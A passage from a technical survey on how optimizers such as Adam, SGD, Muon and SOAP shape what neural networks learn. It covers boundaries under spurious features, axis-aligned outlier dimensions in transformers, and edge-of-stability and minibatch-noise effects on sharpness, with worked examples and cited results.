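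The network had one hidden layer of ReLU units, and its output weights were fixed during training. If a hidden unit that pushes the output towards "yes" initially tilts upwards, it responds more to the upper "yes" cluster than to the lower one. Its gradient therefore has a small upward part and a large horizontal part. Under gradient descent, the horizontal part dominates and turns the unit towards the horizontal axis. As the unit turns, it responds more evenly to the two clusters, and the upward part of its gradient fades. Every unit ends up horizontal, and the boundary is a straight vertical line.

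Sign descent gives both parts the same size. The "yes" units move along (1, 1) or (1, −1), depending on whether they initially lean up or down. The vertical steps of the "no" units alternate between up and down and cancel out, so these units end up pointing along (−1, 0). In a wide network, the score near the boundary is proportional to 3x₁ + |x₂|, so the boundary bends at the horizontal axis.

The proofs assume unlimited data and a loss that decreases linearly with the score, and they use sign descent in place of Adam. In experiments with 5,000 examples, the logistic loss and full Adam, the boundaries had shapes similar to those in the proofs. The difference in mechanism was much clearer than the difference in performance, since Adam's test accuracy was only 0.32 percentage points higher at comparable training loss.

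The gap was larger when the training data contained a spurious feature, one that predicts the label in training but not reliably elsewhere. In one experiment, training images of the digit 0 had a red patch and images of 1 and 2 had a green patch, and the colours were swapped for testing. In the Dominoes test, each image showed a digit above a car or truck. The vehicle always determined the label, while the digit matched the label 95% of the time. Another task used inputs made of ±1 values, where a rule on eight of the values predicted the label reliably and a simpler clue predicted it less reliably.

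| Test | SGD | Adam |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Swapped patches, accuracy | 66.6% | 86% |
| Dominoes, accuracy on the worst group | 0.8% | 14.2% |
| Dominoes, worst group after retraining the last layer | 71.0% | 84.7% |
| ±1 values, accuracy | 89.6% | 97.9% |

Adam also did better on the worst groups in four standard datasets of photographs and text. But its 14.2% in Dominoes is a poor result, so the network trained with Adam relied heavily on the digit too. Retraining the last layer shows that both networks had learned a good deal about the vehicles and that Adam's features were more useful. The comparison with ±1 values is especially informative because Vasudeva and colleagues made it at comparable training loss.

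### When the weak features are useless

In 2017, Wilson and colleagues reported nearly the reverse. In the problem they constructed, the first input is the label itself, +1 or −1, and the next two are always 1. Each positive training example also has one input that is nonzero only for that example, and each negative example has five. Only the first input helps classify new examples.

Suppose there are 60 positive and 40 negative training examples. Gradient descent on the squared loss puts a weight of about 0.97 on the first input and 0.013 on each constant input, and it classifies every new example correctly. Adam without ε gives every active weight the same size, ¼. The inputs unique to each training example make the training scores exactly right, but they are absent from new examples. Adam therefore labels every new example positive, including the negative ones, which score −¼ + ¼ + ¼ =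 ¼.

Wilson and colleagues also compared the optimizers on image classification, character-level language modelling and two parsing tasks. Adaptive methods, including Adam, generalized worse than SGD even when they matched or beat its training loss. Those results come from the networks of 2017, and the later tests with spurious features show that the pattern doesn't hold for every model and measure.

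The two constructed problems are compatible because Adam enlarges the influence of inputs with small gradients in both. In Wilson and colleagues' problem, those inputs contain no information about new examples, but in the cluster problem, the coordinate with small gradients improves the boundary. The practical tests also differ, since Wilson and colleagues used new data from the same source, while Vasudeva and colleagues mainly tested groups or images in which a shortcut fails. Vasudeva and colleagues acknowledge that a preference for simple features can help on data like the training set.

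Adam doesn't always outperform SGD, even when the test distribution changes. In the experiment with digits and a bright pixel, Dragutinović and colleagues found that SGD could reach a higher peak accuracy than Adam on images without the pixel.

Adam's bent boundary also depends on the direction of the axes. In *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?*, DePavia, Charisopoulos and Willett (2025) rotated the three clusters by less than 6 degrees. This gave the large horizontal pull a small vertical component, whose sign no longer depended on which way a unit leaned. Sign descent made this component as large as the horizontal one, so all the units moved along the same diagonal. Sign descent and Adam now both learned a straight boundary, which was further from the best one than gradient descent's.

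## How Adam ties structure to coordinate axes

In the three-cluster problem, rotating the data by less than 6 degrees relative to the input axes changed the boundary that Adam learned. A transformer also has internal coordinate axes, and Adam's steps depend on them even though the loss barely does, if at all.

### Rotating the residual stream

A transformer keeps a vector of numbers for each token. Each layer reads this vector by multiplying it by a weight matrix, then adds its result back through another matrix. Researchers call this vector the *residual stream*, and each number in it a dimension or channel.

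Let h be the vector and R any rotation. We can rotate the stream without changing what the model computes:

1. Replace every matrix W that writes to the stream with RW. The stream then contains Rh instead of h.
2. Replace every matrix W that reads from the stream with WRᵀ.
3. Each layer then receives WRᵀRh = Wh, exactly as before.

Normalization, which rescales h before a layer uses it, can break this symmetry. Dividing h by its length preserves the symmetry, because rotation doesn't change length. But standard layer normalization also subtracts the average of the coordinates and multiplies each coordinate by its own learned gain, and both operations depend on the choice of axes.

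In *LLM.int8()*, a paper on running models with 8-bit numbers, Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) found that some coordinates in trained language models are up to 20 times as large as the others. A model with 6.7 billion weights produced about 150,000 of these large values on a text of 2,048 tokens, all in the same six dimensions. Such dimensions are called *outlier dimensions*. If the axes had no special role, a feature should point in a more or less random direction. In a stream with 1,280 dimensions, a feature of length 100 would then add only about 100/√1280, or 2.8, to a typical coordinate. A coordinate system whose axes differ from other directions, as they do in these models, is a *privileged basis*.

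### Why Adam can see the axes

Suppose the gradient for two weights is (4, 3). If we rotate the coordinate system so that the gradient lies on the first axis, the gradient becomes (5, 0). Gradient descent takes the same step in both systems, but the step has different coordinates in each.

Adam squares each entry of the gradient, and squaring before a rotation gives a different result from squaring after it. For example, one rotation turns (4, 3) into (5, 0), and squaring those entries gives (25, 0). Squaring (4, 3) first gives (16, 9), which the same rotation turns into (18.2, −2.4), and −2.4 can't be the square of any real number.

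With its moving averages switched off, Adam changes both weights by the same amount in the original coordinates, so its step is parallel to (1, 1). In the rotated coordinates, it changes only the first weight, because the second has no gradient. That step is parallel to (0.8, 0.6) in the original coordinates. Adam's step from the same point on the same loss therefore depends on the coordinates we use.

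An optimizer is *rotation-equivariant* if rotating the coordinates of the weights simply rotates its training path. SGD has this property, with or without momentum, but Adam does not. Adam's path changes in the same way as the coordinates only when we reorder the axes or flip their signs.

This lets Adam favour the axes, but it doesn't explain why a few coordinates become huge. A step of sign descent changes every weight by the same amount, so no coordinate has an obvious advantage.

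### Tracing the outliers to the optimizer

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, looked for the cause in a language model with 200 million weights. They counted a dimension as an outlier if its absolute value exceeded 6 on any token in a batch of about 131,000. A typical layer had 20 to 60 outliers among its 1,280 dimensions.

They also used *kurtosis*, a measure that needs no threshold. It is the average fourth power of the numbers' distances from their mean, divided by the square of their variance. Kurtosis is 3 for a bell curve and higher when a few values are extreme. If features point in random directions, the coordinates of a token's vector should roughly follow a bell curve, so kurtosis well above 3 indicates a privileged basis.

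For example, a vector with 1,279 coordinates that follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1, and one coordinate equal to 36, has a kurtosis of about 325. A random rotation lowers the kurtosis to about 3 and leaves typical coordinates of about 1.4, but the vector's length is still about 51. Kurtosis therefore detects large values that lie on the axes but can miss a vector that is large in some other direction.

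Elhage and colleagues found kurtosis far above 3 in their model's activations, but almost exactly 3 after they rotated them at random. They then tested two explanations other than the optimizer.

When layer normalization was replaced with a version that doesn't subtract the mean and has a single gain for all coordinates, the model trained equally well and its outliers were, if anything, more extreme.

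*Numerical precision.* Computers round numbers, and the rounding errors depend on the coordinates. Keeping large and small features in separate coordinates might reduce these errors. But when the researchers rotated the finished model, its loss changed much less than it varies between random seeds.

Rounding could still matter during training, so they also trained two models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers. In one, every layer used the same rotation. Its stream had a kurtosis of about 3, but the outliers reappeared in the coordinates that the layers shared. In the other, each read from the stream and each write to it had its own rotation, and only slight traces of the outliers remained. Both models reached essentially the same loss as the ordinary one.

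The layers therefore produce the outliers together, in whatever coordinates they share. This is consistent with Adam being the cause, because Adam keeps its running averages in the coordinates of the layers' weights. The equal losses also show that a transformer of this size doesn't need axis-aligned outliers. But the researchers had ruled out the alternatives without trying another optimizer, and they wrote, "we cannot claim to have conclusively put the blame on Adam".

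*Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) trained GPT-2, an older language model, using Adam in rotated weight coordinates. Some rotations improved Adam's performance and others made it worse. Adam can thus benefit from some coordinate systems even though the model doesn't need outliers on the axes of its residual stream.

### Changing the optimizer

Training the same network with SGD tests Adam's role more directly. In a transformer with 12 million weights, trained on simple children's stories, excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 under Adam but stayed near 0 throughout training under SGD with momentum. Both runs reached the same loss, so a difference in fit can't explain the result.

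However, the comparison is small, and SGD needed about 16 times as many steps. SGD also lacks Adam's separate step sizes for different weights, so the experiment can't show whether the axes or the unequal steps matter more. Its kurtosis measurements also can't show whether the SGD model had large activations in directions away from the axes.

In *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, He, Noci and colleagues (2024) kept the unequal steps but changed the axes by using SOAP, an optimizer that runs AdamW in rotated coordinates. SOAP derives these coordinates from the gradients and updates them during training. The table shows models with 125 million weights, all trained with the same peak learning rate and ε. The paper's version of kurtosis first averages the size of each coordinate over many inputs, and it equals 1 when all coordinates are equally large.

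| Transformer block | Kurtosis, AdamW | Kurtosis, SOAP | Perplexity, AdamW | Perplexity, SOAP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 61.4 | 5.1 | 15.40 | 14.80 |
| Gated attention | 28.8 | 16.7 | 14.99 | 14.65 |
| No standard normalization layers | 12.0 | 1.2 | 14.96 | 14.71 |

SOAP reduced both the outliers and the perplexity in every block. This is evidence that good prediction doesn't require outlier dimensions, even though Dettmers and colleagues had found more of them in models with lower perplexity.

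The difference matters in practice because a few huge values use up most of the range of an 8-bit number. Converting the standard AdamW model to 8 bits raised its perplexity from 15.40 to 59.0, while with SOAP, perplexity rose only from 14.80 to 16.43.

Architecture also matters. With AdamW unchanged, removing the standard normalization layers lowered kurtosis from 61.4 to 12.0. This doesn't contradict Elhage and colleagues, who removed only the axis-dependent parts of normalization. He and colleagues likewise found large outliers with a normalization that has no learned gains. They suggest that extreme outliers come from combining normalization before each layer with an optimizer that has a separate step size for each weight.

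Adam's settings also affect outliers. Lowering the peak learning rate from 0.001 to 0.0003 reduced them without slowing training. Raising ε, which makes the steps depend less on each weight's gradient history, usually reduced them too. In a model with 7 billion weights, raising ε from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁵ cut peak kurtosis from over 600 to under 10 but slowed training considerably. Removing the standard normalization layers reduced kurtosis by a similar amount without slowing training.

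Replacing Adam with Muon reduces the outliers but doesn't remove them. *Outlier Safe Pre Training* (2025), the notes released with a set of models with 1.4 billion weights, reports an excess kurtosis of 1,819 with Adam and 361 with Muon alone. Muon treats all rotations of a weight matrix alike, but a normalization layer with a separate gain for each coordinate still distinguishes the axes. The accompanying paper, *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025), combines Muon with a single-gain normalization and an extra learned matrix at the embeddings.

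### A test for update rules

Applying the same rotation to two matrices A and B also leaves the model's output unchanged if the model uses only their product ABᵀ, as it does with query and key weights. Singh gives a general test of which optimizers respect this symmetry.

Suppose an optimizer uses only the current gradient matrix G. Rotating A and B by Q turns G into GQ, so an equivariant rule must turn its step Δ into ΔQ. Singh proves that this happens exactly when the step has the form

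Δ = H(GGᵀ)G,

where H is any matrix computed from GGᵀ. Such a rule passes because GGᵀ, like ABᵀ, doesn't change under the rotation.

For gradient descent, H is the step size η times the identity matrix. For Muon without momentum, H is η(GGᵀ)^(−1/2), and multiplying it by G gives the update ηUVᵀ. A rule that applies the same function to each entry of G passes only if that function is linear, so sign descent fails.

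Steepest descent under a norm doesn't depend on the choice of coordinate axes if rotation leaves the norm unchanged. Rotating (4, 3) to (5, 0) keeps the Euclidean length at 5 but raises the largest absolute entry from 4 to 5. Sign descent is steepest descent under the norm given by that largest entry, which is why it depends on the axes.

Singh then compared nine optimizers on *matrix sensing*. The task was to recover a 40 × 40 matrix of rank 3 from about 460 random weighted sums of its 1,600 entries. Infinitely many matrices fit these sums, including many of much higher rank. Each optimizer searched for a fit by training two factors from small random values. The recovery error is the size of the difference between the recovered matrix and the true one, divided by the size of the true matrix.

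| Group | Optimizers | Recovery error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rotation-equivariant | gradient descent, scalar-Adam, Muon, Shampoo | at most 0.313 in every run |
| Not equivariant | Adam, RMSProp, Signum, Lion, Adafactor | at least 0.337 in every run |

Scalar-Adam is a version of Adam that divides the updates to all weights by one shared number. The two groups of optimizers don't overlap, but the gap between them is narrow, and each optimizer had only three runs. Singh also chose the learning rate that gave each optimizer its best recovery. Muon moved into the other group when it used the rate that fitted the data fastest.

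Two exceptions show that equivariance alone doesn't determine which solution an optimizer finds. Signum isn't equivariant, but it recovered the matrix almost perfectly when its step size shrank slowly over a long run. Shampoo is equivariant, but with fixed damping (a constant added to stabilize its steps), it did worse than Adam at four of the five matrix sizes in a larger experiment. Both results are consistent with the theorem, which guarantees only that rotated copies of a model stay rotated copies. The solution also depends on how fast an optimizer grows small singular values compared with large ones. This difference in growth rates causes gradient descent's low-rank bias.

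### Axes or unequal steps

To find out why Adam did worse, Singh moved gradually from Adam to scalar-Adam. The intermediate optimizers divide by

(√v̂ + ε)^p (s + ε)^(1−p),

where s is the square root of the average of v̂ over all weights. Setting p = 1 gives Adam, and p = 0 gives scalar-Adam. As p fell, both the recovery error and the effective rank of the solution fell steadily.

But lowering p removes both the dependence on the axes and the unequal step sizes. To separate these effects, Singh used another version that shares one denominator within each row of a factor. Rotation only mixes entries within the same row, so this version is equivariant, but step sizes can still differ between rows.

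| Denominator | Equivariant? | Recovery error | Effective rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One per weight (Adam) | no | 0.570 | 14.5 |
| One per row | yes | 0.461 | 9.0 |
| One for all weights (scalar-Adam) | yes | 0.201 | 5.4 |

Restoring the symmetry closed about 30% of the gap in recovery error and 60% of the gap in effective rank. Unequal step sizes account for the rest. They also make Adam faster, since scalar-Adam needed about eight times as many steps to fit the data.

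Singh also found a difference between Adam and gradient descent on real data, when filling in missing entries of images that record many wavelengths of light for each pixel. At the same training loss, the distance from gradient descent's matrix was at least 293 times as large for Adam as for scalar-Adam. Shrinking Adam's step size by more than a factor of 1,000 didn't eliminate this difference.

Singh used Adam to train pairs of small transformers on addition modulo 47. The models in each pair were copies with differently rotated query and key weights, trained on the same data in the same order. Control pairs differed only by random changes of about 10⁻⁷. After the first update, the outputs of the rotated pair differed about 10,000 times as much as those of the control pair. By the end of training, the products of the rotated pair's query and key weights differed by 56% relative to their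 size. Rotation doesn't change these products, so the models had learned different attention patterns, not just rotated versions of the same one.

With SGD and scalar-Adam, the rotated pairs stayed as close as the controls. Muon's rotated pairs drifted apart later, but so did its controls, which suggests that rounding errors caused the drift. The 56% gap therefore comes from a choice of coordinates that had no effect on the function at the start of training.

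### Does the finished model rely on its outliers?

Dettmers and colleagues tested this by setting the outlier dimensions to zero. Each model had at most seven, but removing them raised perplexity by 600–1,000%. The largest attention weight fell, on average, from about 40% to 20%. Removing seven random dimensions instead raised perplexity by about 0.1%. Random dimensions contain much smaller values, so the two tests didn't remove equally large activations, but the models clearly depend on the outliers.

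The test doesn't show that the model needs its outliers to lie on axes. If the model's normalization doesn't depend on the axes, we can rotate the finished model by the three steps above without changing the function it computes. Its outliers would then point in directions between the axes, and removing those directions would do exactly as much damage as before.

Models probably don't need aligned outliers to train well, since the rotated models and those trained with SOAP did as well as or better than ordinary ones with far less alignment. The choice of axis also seems arbitrary. In *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) compared three training runs of Pythia-410m, a language model with 410 million weights, with different random seeds. The three largest channels in each run were different from those in the other two.

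The paper studies *massive activations*, which are values hundreds or thousands of times the typical size that appear at one or a few tokens, usually including the first. These tokens also tend to be *attention sinks*, which receive a large share of attention despite carrying little information. An attention head's weights must add up to 1, so the head has to assign attention somewhere even when no token is useful to it.

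Adam may help keep these activations large. In Pythia-410m, the raw gradient would make the weights behind a large channel grow at a relative rate of about 0.0001, while weight decay shrinks them at 0.01, so the channel should fade. But Adam divides a small, steady gradient by its typical size, which is also small, and this raises the growth rate above 0.01. McClendon and colleagues calculated these rates from saved checkpoints and didn't train a model with SGD. The rates also don't explain which large channels survive, since channels that later collapsed had similar rates.

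The surviving channels partly substitute for each other. Partway through Pythia-410m's training, removing any one channel lowered attention on the sink by at most 0.015. Removing the top three together lowered it by 0.08, about three times the sum of their separate effects. Testing one channel at a time would therefore underestimate how much the model relies on the group.

### Large activations without the axes

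Kurtosis can't show whether Adam makes the vectors themselves larger, but their length can, because rotation doesn't change it. In *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024) measured vector length in a small transformer trained on character sequences. The model usually had to predict the next character from the current one, but after certain trigger characters it had to copy the character before the trigger.

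| Training of a three-layer model | Attention sink | Very long vector at the first token |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adam, softmax attention | yes | yes |
| SGD, softmax attention | yes | no |
| Adam, ReLU attention | no | no |

The first token's vector kept growing throughout training with Adam but not with SGD, so in this task Adam affects the size of activations as well as their direction. Guo and colleagues also removed the first block of a similar model trained with Adam, and both the long vector and the attention sink in the next layer disappeared. The Adam model therefore appears to use the long vector to produce its sink, though removing a whole block removes other things too. The SGD model formed a sink without a long vector, so one network can depend on a structure that another doesn't need for the same function.

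Attention sinks can also disappear while massive activations remain. According to *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026), this happens when softmax is changed so that a head's attention weights can add up to less than 1.

Some outliers in larger models are easier to do without than others. GPT-OSS, a family of open-weight models from OpenAI, has a built-in learned alternative to attending to a sink token. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) found neither attention sinks nor massive activations in it, but certain dimensions were still consistently large across most tokens. The paper argues that such outliers are essential for training, because normalization divides by the size of the whole vector, so a large value in one dimension scales down all the others. This rescaling depends on the vector's length, so a large component in any direction could produce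 it equally well, whether or not it lay on an axis.

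## How step size and minibatch noise exclude sharp solutions

Many of the results so far assume steps that are very small or that shrink during training. Steps of ordinary size add a restriction, because gradient descent can't settle where the loss curves too steeply. The step size therefore helps determine which solutions training can reach, even among those with equal loss.

### The stability limit

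Take a single weight w with the loss ½cw², where c is the curvature. The gradient is cw, so a step of gradient descent gives

w ← (1 − ηc)w.

With η = 0.1, the outcome depends on c.

| Curvature | Each step multiplies w by | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.5 | approaches zero from one side |
| 15 | −0.5 | overshoots, but by less each time |
| 20 | −1 | jumps back and forth forever |
| 25 | −1.5 | overshoots by more each time |

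Gradient descent converges only if c is below 2/η, which is 20 here. The minimum has zero loss in every row, so differences in convergence come only from how fast the loss rises nearby.

For a network, the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, takes the place of c. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions. Near a minimum, the displacement along each direction shrinks or grows separately, so a curvature above the limit in any one direction prevents convergence. The limit therefore applies to the largest eigenvalue, called the *sharpness*. Momentum raises the limit to (2 + 2β)/η, or 38 for η = 0.1 and β = 0.9.

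### One product, many sharpnesses

Suppose a model multiplies its input by two weights, x and y, and has the loss ½(xy − 1)². Every minimum has xy = 1, so the model computes the same function at all of them. Their sharpness is x² + y², which is 2 at (1, 1) and about 9.1 at (3, 1/3). With η = 0.5, the limit on sharpness is 4, so gradient descent can settle at (1, 1) but not at (3, 1/3), unless it starts exactly there. Among the minima with positive weights, only those between (0.52, 1.93) and (1.93, 0.52) are below the limit.

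Suppose training starts close to an excluded minimum, at (3, 0.34), with η = 0.3 and a sharpness limit of 6.7. The loss is 0.0002 at first, but the error xy − 1 changes sign at each step and grows, and after nine steps the loss is 2.2. The weights then settle near (1.69, 0.59), where the sharpness is 3.2. With η = 0.5, the weights grow without bound from the same start, so excluding a sharp minimum doesn't guarantee that training finds a flatter one.

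The move towards flatter minima follows from a short calculation. If e is the error xy − 1, a step turns x into x − ηey and y into y − ηex. Squaring and subtracting gives

x² − y² ← (1 − η²e²)(x² − y²).

Errors of either sign reduce the difference between x² and y² because e appears only as a square. For the same product, more equal weights give lower sharpness. With very small steps, the factor stays so close to 1 that the difference hardly changes before the error vanishes. *Good regularity creates large learning rate implicit biases* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) studies this balancing effect and shows that it depends on the loss function as well as the step size. Large steps did not balance the weights on another function that has the same minima but rises much more steeply away from them.

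In this example, training ended at 3.2, far below the limit of 6.7. Zhu, Wang and colleagues note in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (2022) that such gaps are common in matrix factorization, whereas deep networks often finish just below the limit.

### Networks at the edge of stability

In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) tracked the sharpness of networks during full-batch training. Sharpness tends to rise while it is below 2/η, a tendency they call *progressive sharpening*. In one convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 with nearly infinitesimal steps, it rose from 6.3 to about 2,228. Keeping it below 2/η throughout would require a step size under 0.0009, which would make training impractically slow.

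In a smaller network trained with η = 0.01, the sharpness reached its limit of 200. The weights then began to oscillate along the sharpest direction, and about 215 steps later the oscillations were large enough to make the loss jump. They would have kept growing on a quadratic loss, but here the sharpness stayed near 200 and the loss kept decreasing over long periods, although it fluctuated from step to step. This regime is called the *edge of stability*.

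To check that the step size was holding the sharpness down, Cohen and colleagues reduced the step size partway through a run, which raised the limit on sharpness from 200 to 300. The sharpness started to climb immediately and levelled off at the new limit.

Researchers have not yet explained why networks sharpen. Networks sharpen less when they are wide or shallow, or when the task is easy. With cross-entropy loss, sharpness falls late in training because the loss flattens as the margins grow. The limit may then stop affecting the network, although it has already changed the path of training.

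### How oscillations lower the sharpness

*Self-Stabilization* (Damian, Nichani and Lee, 2022) explains why the oscillations don't grow forever. Let z be the displacement of the weights along the sharpest direction, and let h be the sharpness S minus 2/η.

1. While z is small, each step lowers the loss and raises the sharpness, so h grows by ηα per step. The number α measures how strongly following the gradient of the loss increases the sharpness.
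2. Once h is positive, each step turns z into −(1 + ηh)z. If the limit is 200 and the sharpness is 210, z grows by 10% per step, or about tenfold in 24 steps.
3. At a displaced point, the gradient of the loss contains an extra term, ½z²∇S, where ∇S is the gradient of the sharpness. Moving against the gradient therefore also lowers the sharpness. The term is the same on both sides of the valley, so the effects of successive steps add up. The change in h per step becomes η(α − bz²/2), where b is the squared length of ∇S, and the sharpness falls once |z| exceeds √(2α/b).
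4. When the sharpness drops below the limit, the oscillations shrink and the cycle starts again.

A quadratic loss has the same curvature everywhere, so ∇S is zero, the third step never happens, and the weights diverge.

Apart from the oscillations, gradient descent then minimizes the loss as if it were constrained to keep the sharpness at or below 2/η. Damian and colleagues prove this under several conditions, including that training keeps pushing the sharpness up and that the curvature reaches the limit in only one direction.

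Some variants of gradient descent keep reducing the sharpness after fitting the data. *Understanding Gradient Descent on Edge of Stability in Deep Learning* (Arora, Li and Panigrahi, 2022) proves this for gradient descent with steps of fixed length and for gradient descent on the square root of the loss. Both keep jumping back and forth across the set of minima while drifting along it towards lower sharpness. The proof requires a tiny amount of added noise, but the drift also appeared in experiments without it.

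### The average path

Real networks often have several directions at the limit, and their oscillations interact chaotically. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, avoid this difficulty by describing only the average path, which they call the *central flow*. For one unstable direction, it is

dw/dt = −η[∇L + ½σ²∇S],

where σ² is the average of z². The back-and-forth part of the gradient averages to zero, but the term with ∇S does not. Only one value of σ² keeps the sharpness exactly at the limit, namely 2α/b, which is also where the sharpness stops changing in the third step above. With this value, the second term cancels the part of the gradient step that would raise the sharpness further.

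The equation looks like gradient descent on a loss with a sharpness penalty whose strength adjusts automatically. The penalty is zero while the sharpness is below the limit, and at the limit it is just large enough to stop the sharpness from rising. The step size sets the speed of training and the region in which training can stay, but only its effect on the region changes the path.

Across several architectures, the central flow stayed close to gradient descent's weights, while the path for infinitely small steps moved away from them. The loss along the central flow never rises, so the jumps in the measured loss come from oscillations around the flow. The derivation is informal, and the flow's predictions are less accurate when steps are very large or the loss has large spikes.

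The central flow assumes that the sharpness stays at the limit. Newer models derive this from the motion of the weights. *Edge Flow* (Marion, 2026) uses three equations, for the centre, direction and size of the oscillation. The centre follows the average of the gradients at the two ends of the oscillation, and the size grows or shrinks at the rate S − 2/η. These equations reproduce how the sharpness first overshoots the limit and then settles.

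*Rod Flow* (Regis and Chewi, 2026) treats two successive positions of the weights as the ends of a moving rod. This first version of the model did not capture the start of the oscillations. *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (Regis and Chewi, 2026) corrects this and shows that averaging the rod flow over the cycles of self-stabilization gives the central flow. It also reports that rounding errors of about 10⁻⁸ affect when the oscillations become large, because the oscillations have to grow from some small displacement.

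### Adam's limit can move

Adam divides each weight's step by √v̂, so its stability limit applies to the curvature after the same division. Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) found in *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability* that with β₁ = 0.9, this rescaled sharpness settles near 38/η in full-batch training. Without momentum, the limit is 2/η, which *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) also derives.

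For a single weight with η = 0.001 and √v̂ = 0.01, the curvature limit is 380. If oscillations make the gradients ten times as large for long enough, √v̂ rises to 0.1 and the limit to 3,800. Adam can therefore continue into sharp regions that gradient descent can't enter. In Cohen and colleagues' experiments, the ordinary sharpness usually kept rising after the rescaled sharpness levelled off. They also cite earlier work in which training an image network with an adaptive optimizer produced 40 times the sharpness that SGD did.

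Oscillations still push adaptive optimizers towards lower curvature. Cohen and colleagues show this for RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum. Unlike in gradient descent, the step size alone does not set a fixed ceiling on the sharpness. In 2026, Islamov and colleagues extended the edge of stability to gradient descent under other norms, a family that includes idealized Muon.

### When the limit changes what a network computes

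In the model with the product xy, the limit changes only the relative sizes of the two weights. *Learning threshold neurons via the "edge of stability"* (Ahn, Bubeck and colleagues, 2022) describes a case in which the limit determines whether a network learns to filter out noise.

Each input is a list of d = 200 noisy numbers. One randomly chosen number also contains a signal of +3 or −3, and the network has to identify the sign. It applies ReLU(xᵢ + b) and ReLU(−xᵢ + b) to every number, then sums the results, weighting the first kind of unit by a⁺ and the second by a⁻. If the bias b is zero, each unit lets through half of the noise. A negative b acts as a threshold, so a unit responds only to values above −b.

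The effect of the step size can be seen in a simplified model of early training:

1. The noise adds roughly the same amount to the output for every input. This amount is A × g(b), where A = d(a⁺ + a⁻) and g(b) is the average output of a unit that receives only noise.
2. The two labels are equally common, so the best value of this amount is zero. A = 0 achieves that for every b, and the loss therefore has no preference among biases.
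3. The curvature along A is proportional to g(b)². A more negative bias lowers g(b) and makes the minimum flatter.
4. At b = 0, the minimum is stable only if η is below 8π/d², which is about 0.0006. With smaller steps, A settles and the bias stays near zero. With larger steps, A oscillates and the oscillations push b down until the minimum is flat enough. For η = 0.0025, b has to reach about −0.5.

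When Ahn and colleagues trained the actual network, the change occurred near the predicted step size, and larger steps also improved test accuracy. They held the product of step size and number of steps constant across runs, so the runs with large steps had not simply moved further. The theory covers this small network only early in training, but large steps also lowered the biases in a ResNet-18 that sorted CIFAR-10 images into two classes.

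Low sharpness can also conflict with the preference for small weights. A simple example is the first section's model, r²p + s²q, trained on the input (2, 1) with the answer 5. At an exact fit, the squared length of the weights is r² + s² and the sharpness is 16r² + 4s².

| Fit (r², s²) | Squared length | Sharpness | Stable for η below | Output on (1, −1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (2.5, 0) | 2.5 | 40 | 0.05 | 2.5 |
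| (5/3, 5/3) | 3.33 | 33.3 | 0.06 | 0 |
| (0, 5) | 5 | 20 | 0.1 | −5 |

With tiny steps and tiny initial weights, gradient descent ends near the first row, the fit with the smallest weight norm. With η = 0.06, it can't stay near that fit. The oscillations increase s relative to r until r² is at most 5/3, so the model relies more on its second input. Here the step size changes both the internal weights and the predictions.

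*Conflicting Biases at the Edge of Stability* (Matveev, Fojtik et al., 2026) found the same conflict in networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The final norm and sharpness hardly depended on the step size until it passed a critical value, above which larger steps led to lower sharpness and a larger norm. That value was about 2 divided by the highest sharpness the network reaches with infinitely small steps. Because every run started from the same weights and stopped at the same training loss, this is strong evidence that the step size affects which solution training finds as well as how quickly it gets there.

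### What minibatch noise adds

Minibatch noise makes the stability limit stricter under SGD. Suppose the same value of a weight minimises the loss on each of two training examples, but the curvature there is 0 for one and 24 for the other. The average curvature is 12, so full-batch gradient descent with η = 0.1 multiplies the displacement from the minimum by −0.2 at each step and converges quickly. If SGD uses one randomly chosen example at each step, the factor is either 1 or −1.4, so the displacement never shrinks, and it grows whenever the second example is chosen. SGD therefore can't settle at this minimum, even though both examples have zero gradient there. This agrees with the observation that smaller batches keep sharpness lower in networks, although under SGD the sharpness doesn't level off at a fixed value.

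*The modified loss.* Even stable SGD departs slightly from the path of infinitely small steps. Suppose a pass through the data uses two minibatches with gradients g₁ and g₂. The first step moves the weights by −ηg₁, which changes the second gradient by about −ηH₂g₁, where H₂ is the Hessian for the second minibatch. Averaging over the two possible orders and comparing the result with infinitely small steps shows that SGD behaves as if the loss were

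L + (η/4) × the average of |gₖ|² over the minibatches.

Samuel Smith and colleagues derived this formula for any number of minibatches in 2021. The penalty is η/4 times the average squared length of the minibatch gradients, where η is the step size. This average equals the squared length of the full gradient plus the variance of the minibatch gradients. The full-gradient term is present even without minibatches, and the variance term favours weights at which the minibatch gradients agree. If two minibatches have gradients (1, 0) and (−1, 0), for example, the full gradient is zero, but the penalty is still η/4.

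The formula assumes small steps. Cohen and colleagues found that the full-batch version was slightly more accurate than the usual approximation below the stability limit but failed at the edge of stability. The penalty also disappears once the network fits every example exactly, because every minibatch gradient is then zero.

Label noise, meaning random changes to the labels, prevents the gradients from vanishing. In the model with the loss ½(xy − 1)², suppose each step randomly replaces the label 1 with 1 + s or 1 − s. Near the minima, the average squared gradient is about s²(x² + y²), so the penalty is proportional to the sharpness. SGD therefore drifts along the curve xy = 1 towards (1, 1), even with steps far below the stability limit. The rule for x² − y² gives the same result, since the error never stays at zero and each step shrinks the difference a little. The drift is slow, taking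 roughly 27,000 steps to halve the difference when η = 0.01 and s = 0.5. Arora and colleagues describe earlier proofs that label noise adds a penalty based on the Hessian in more general models.

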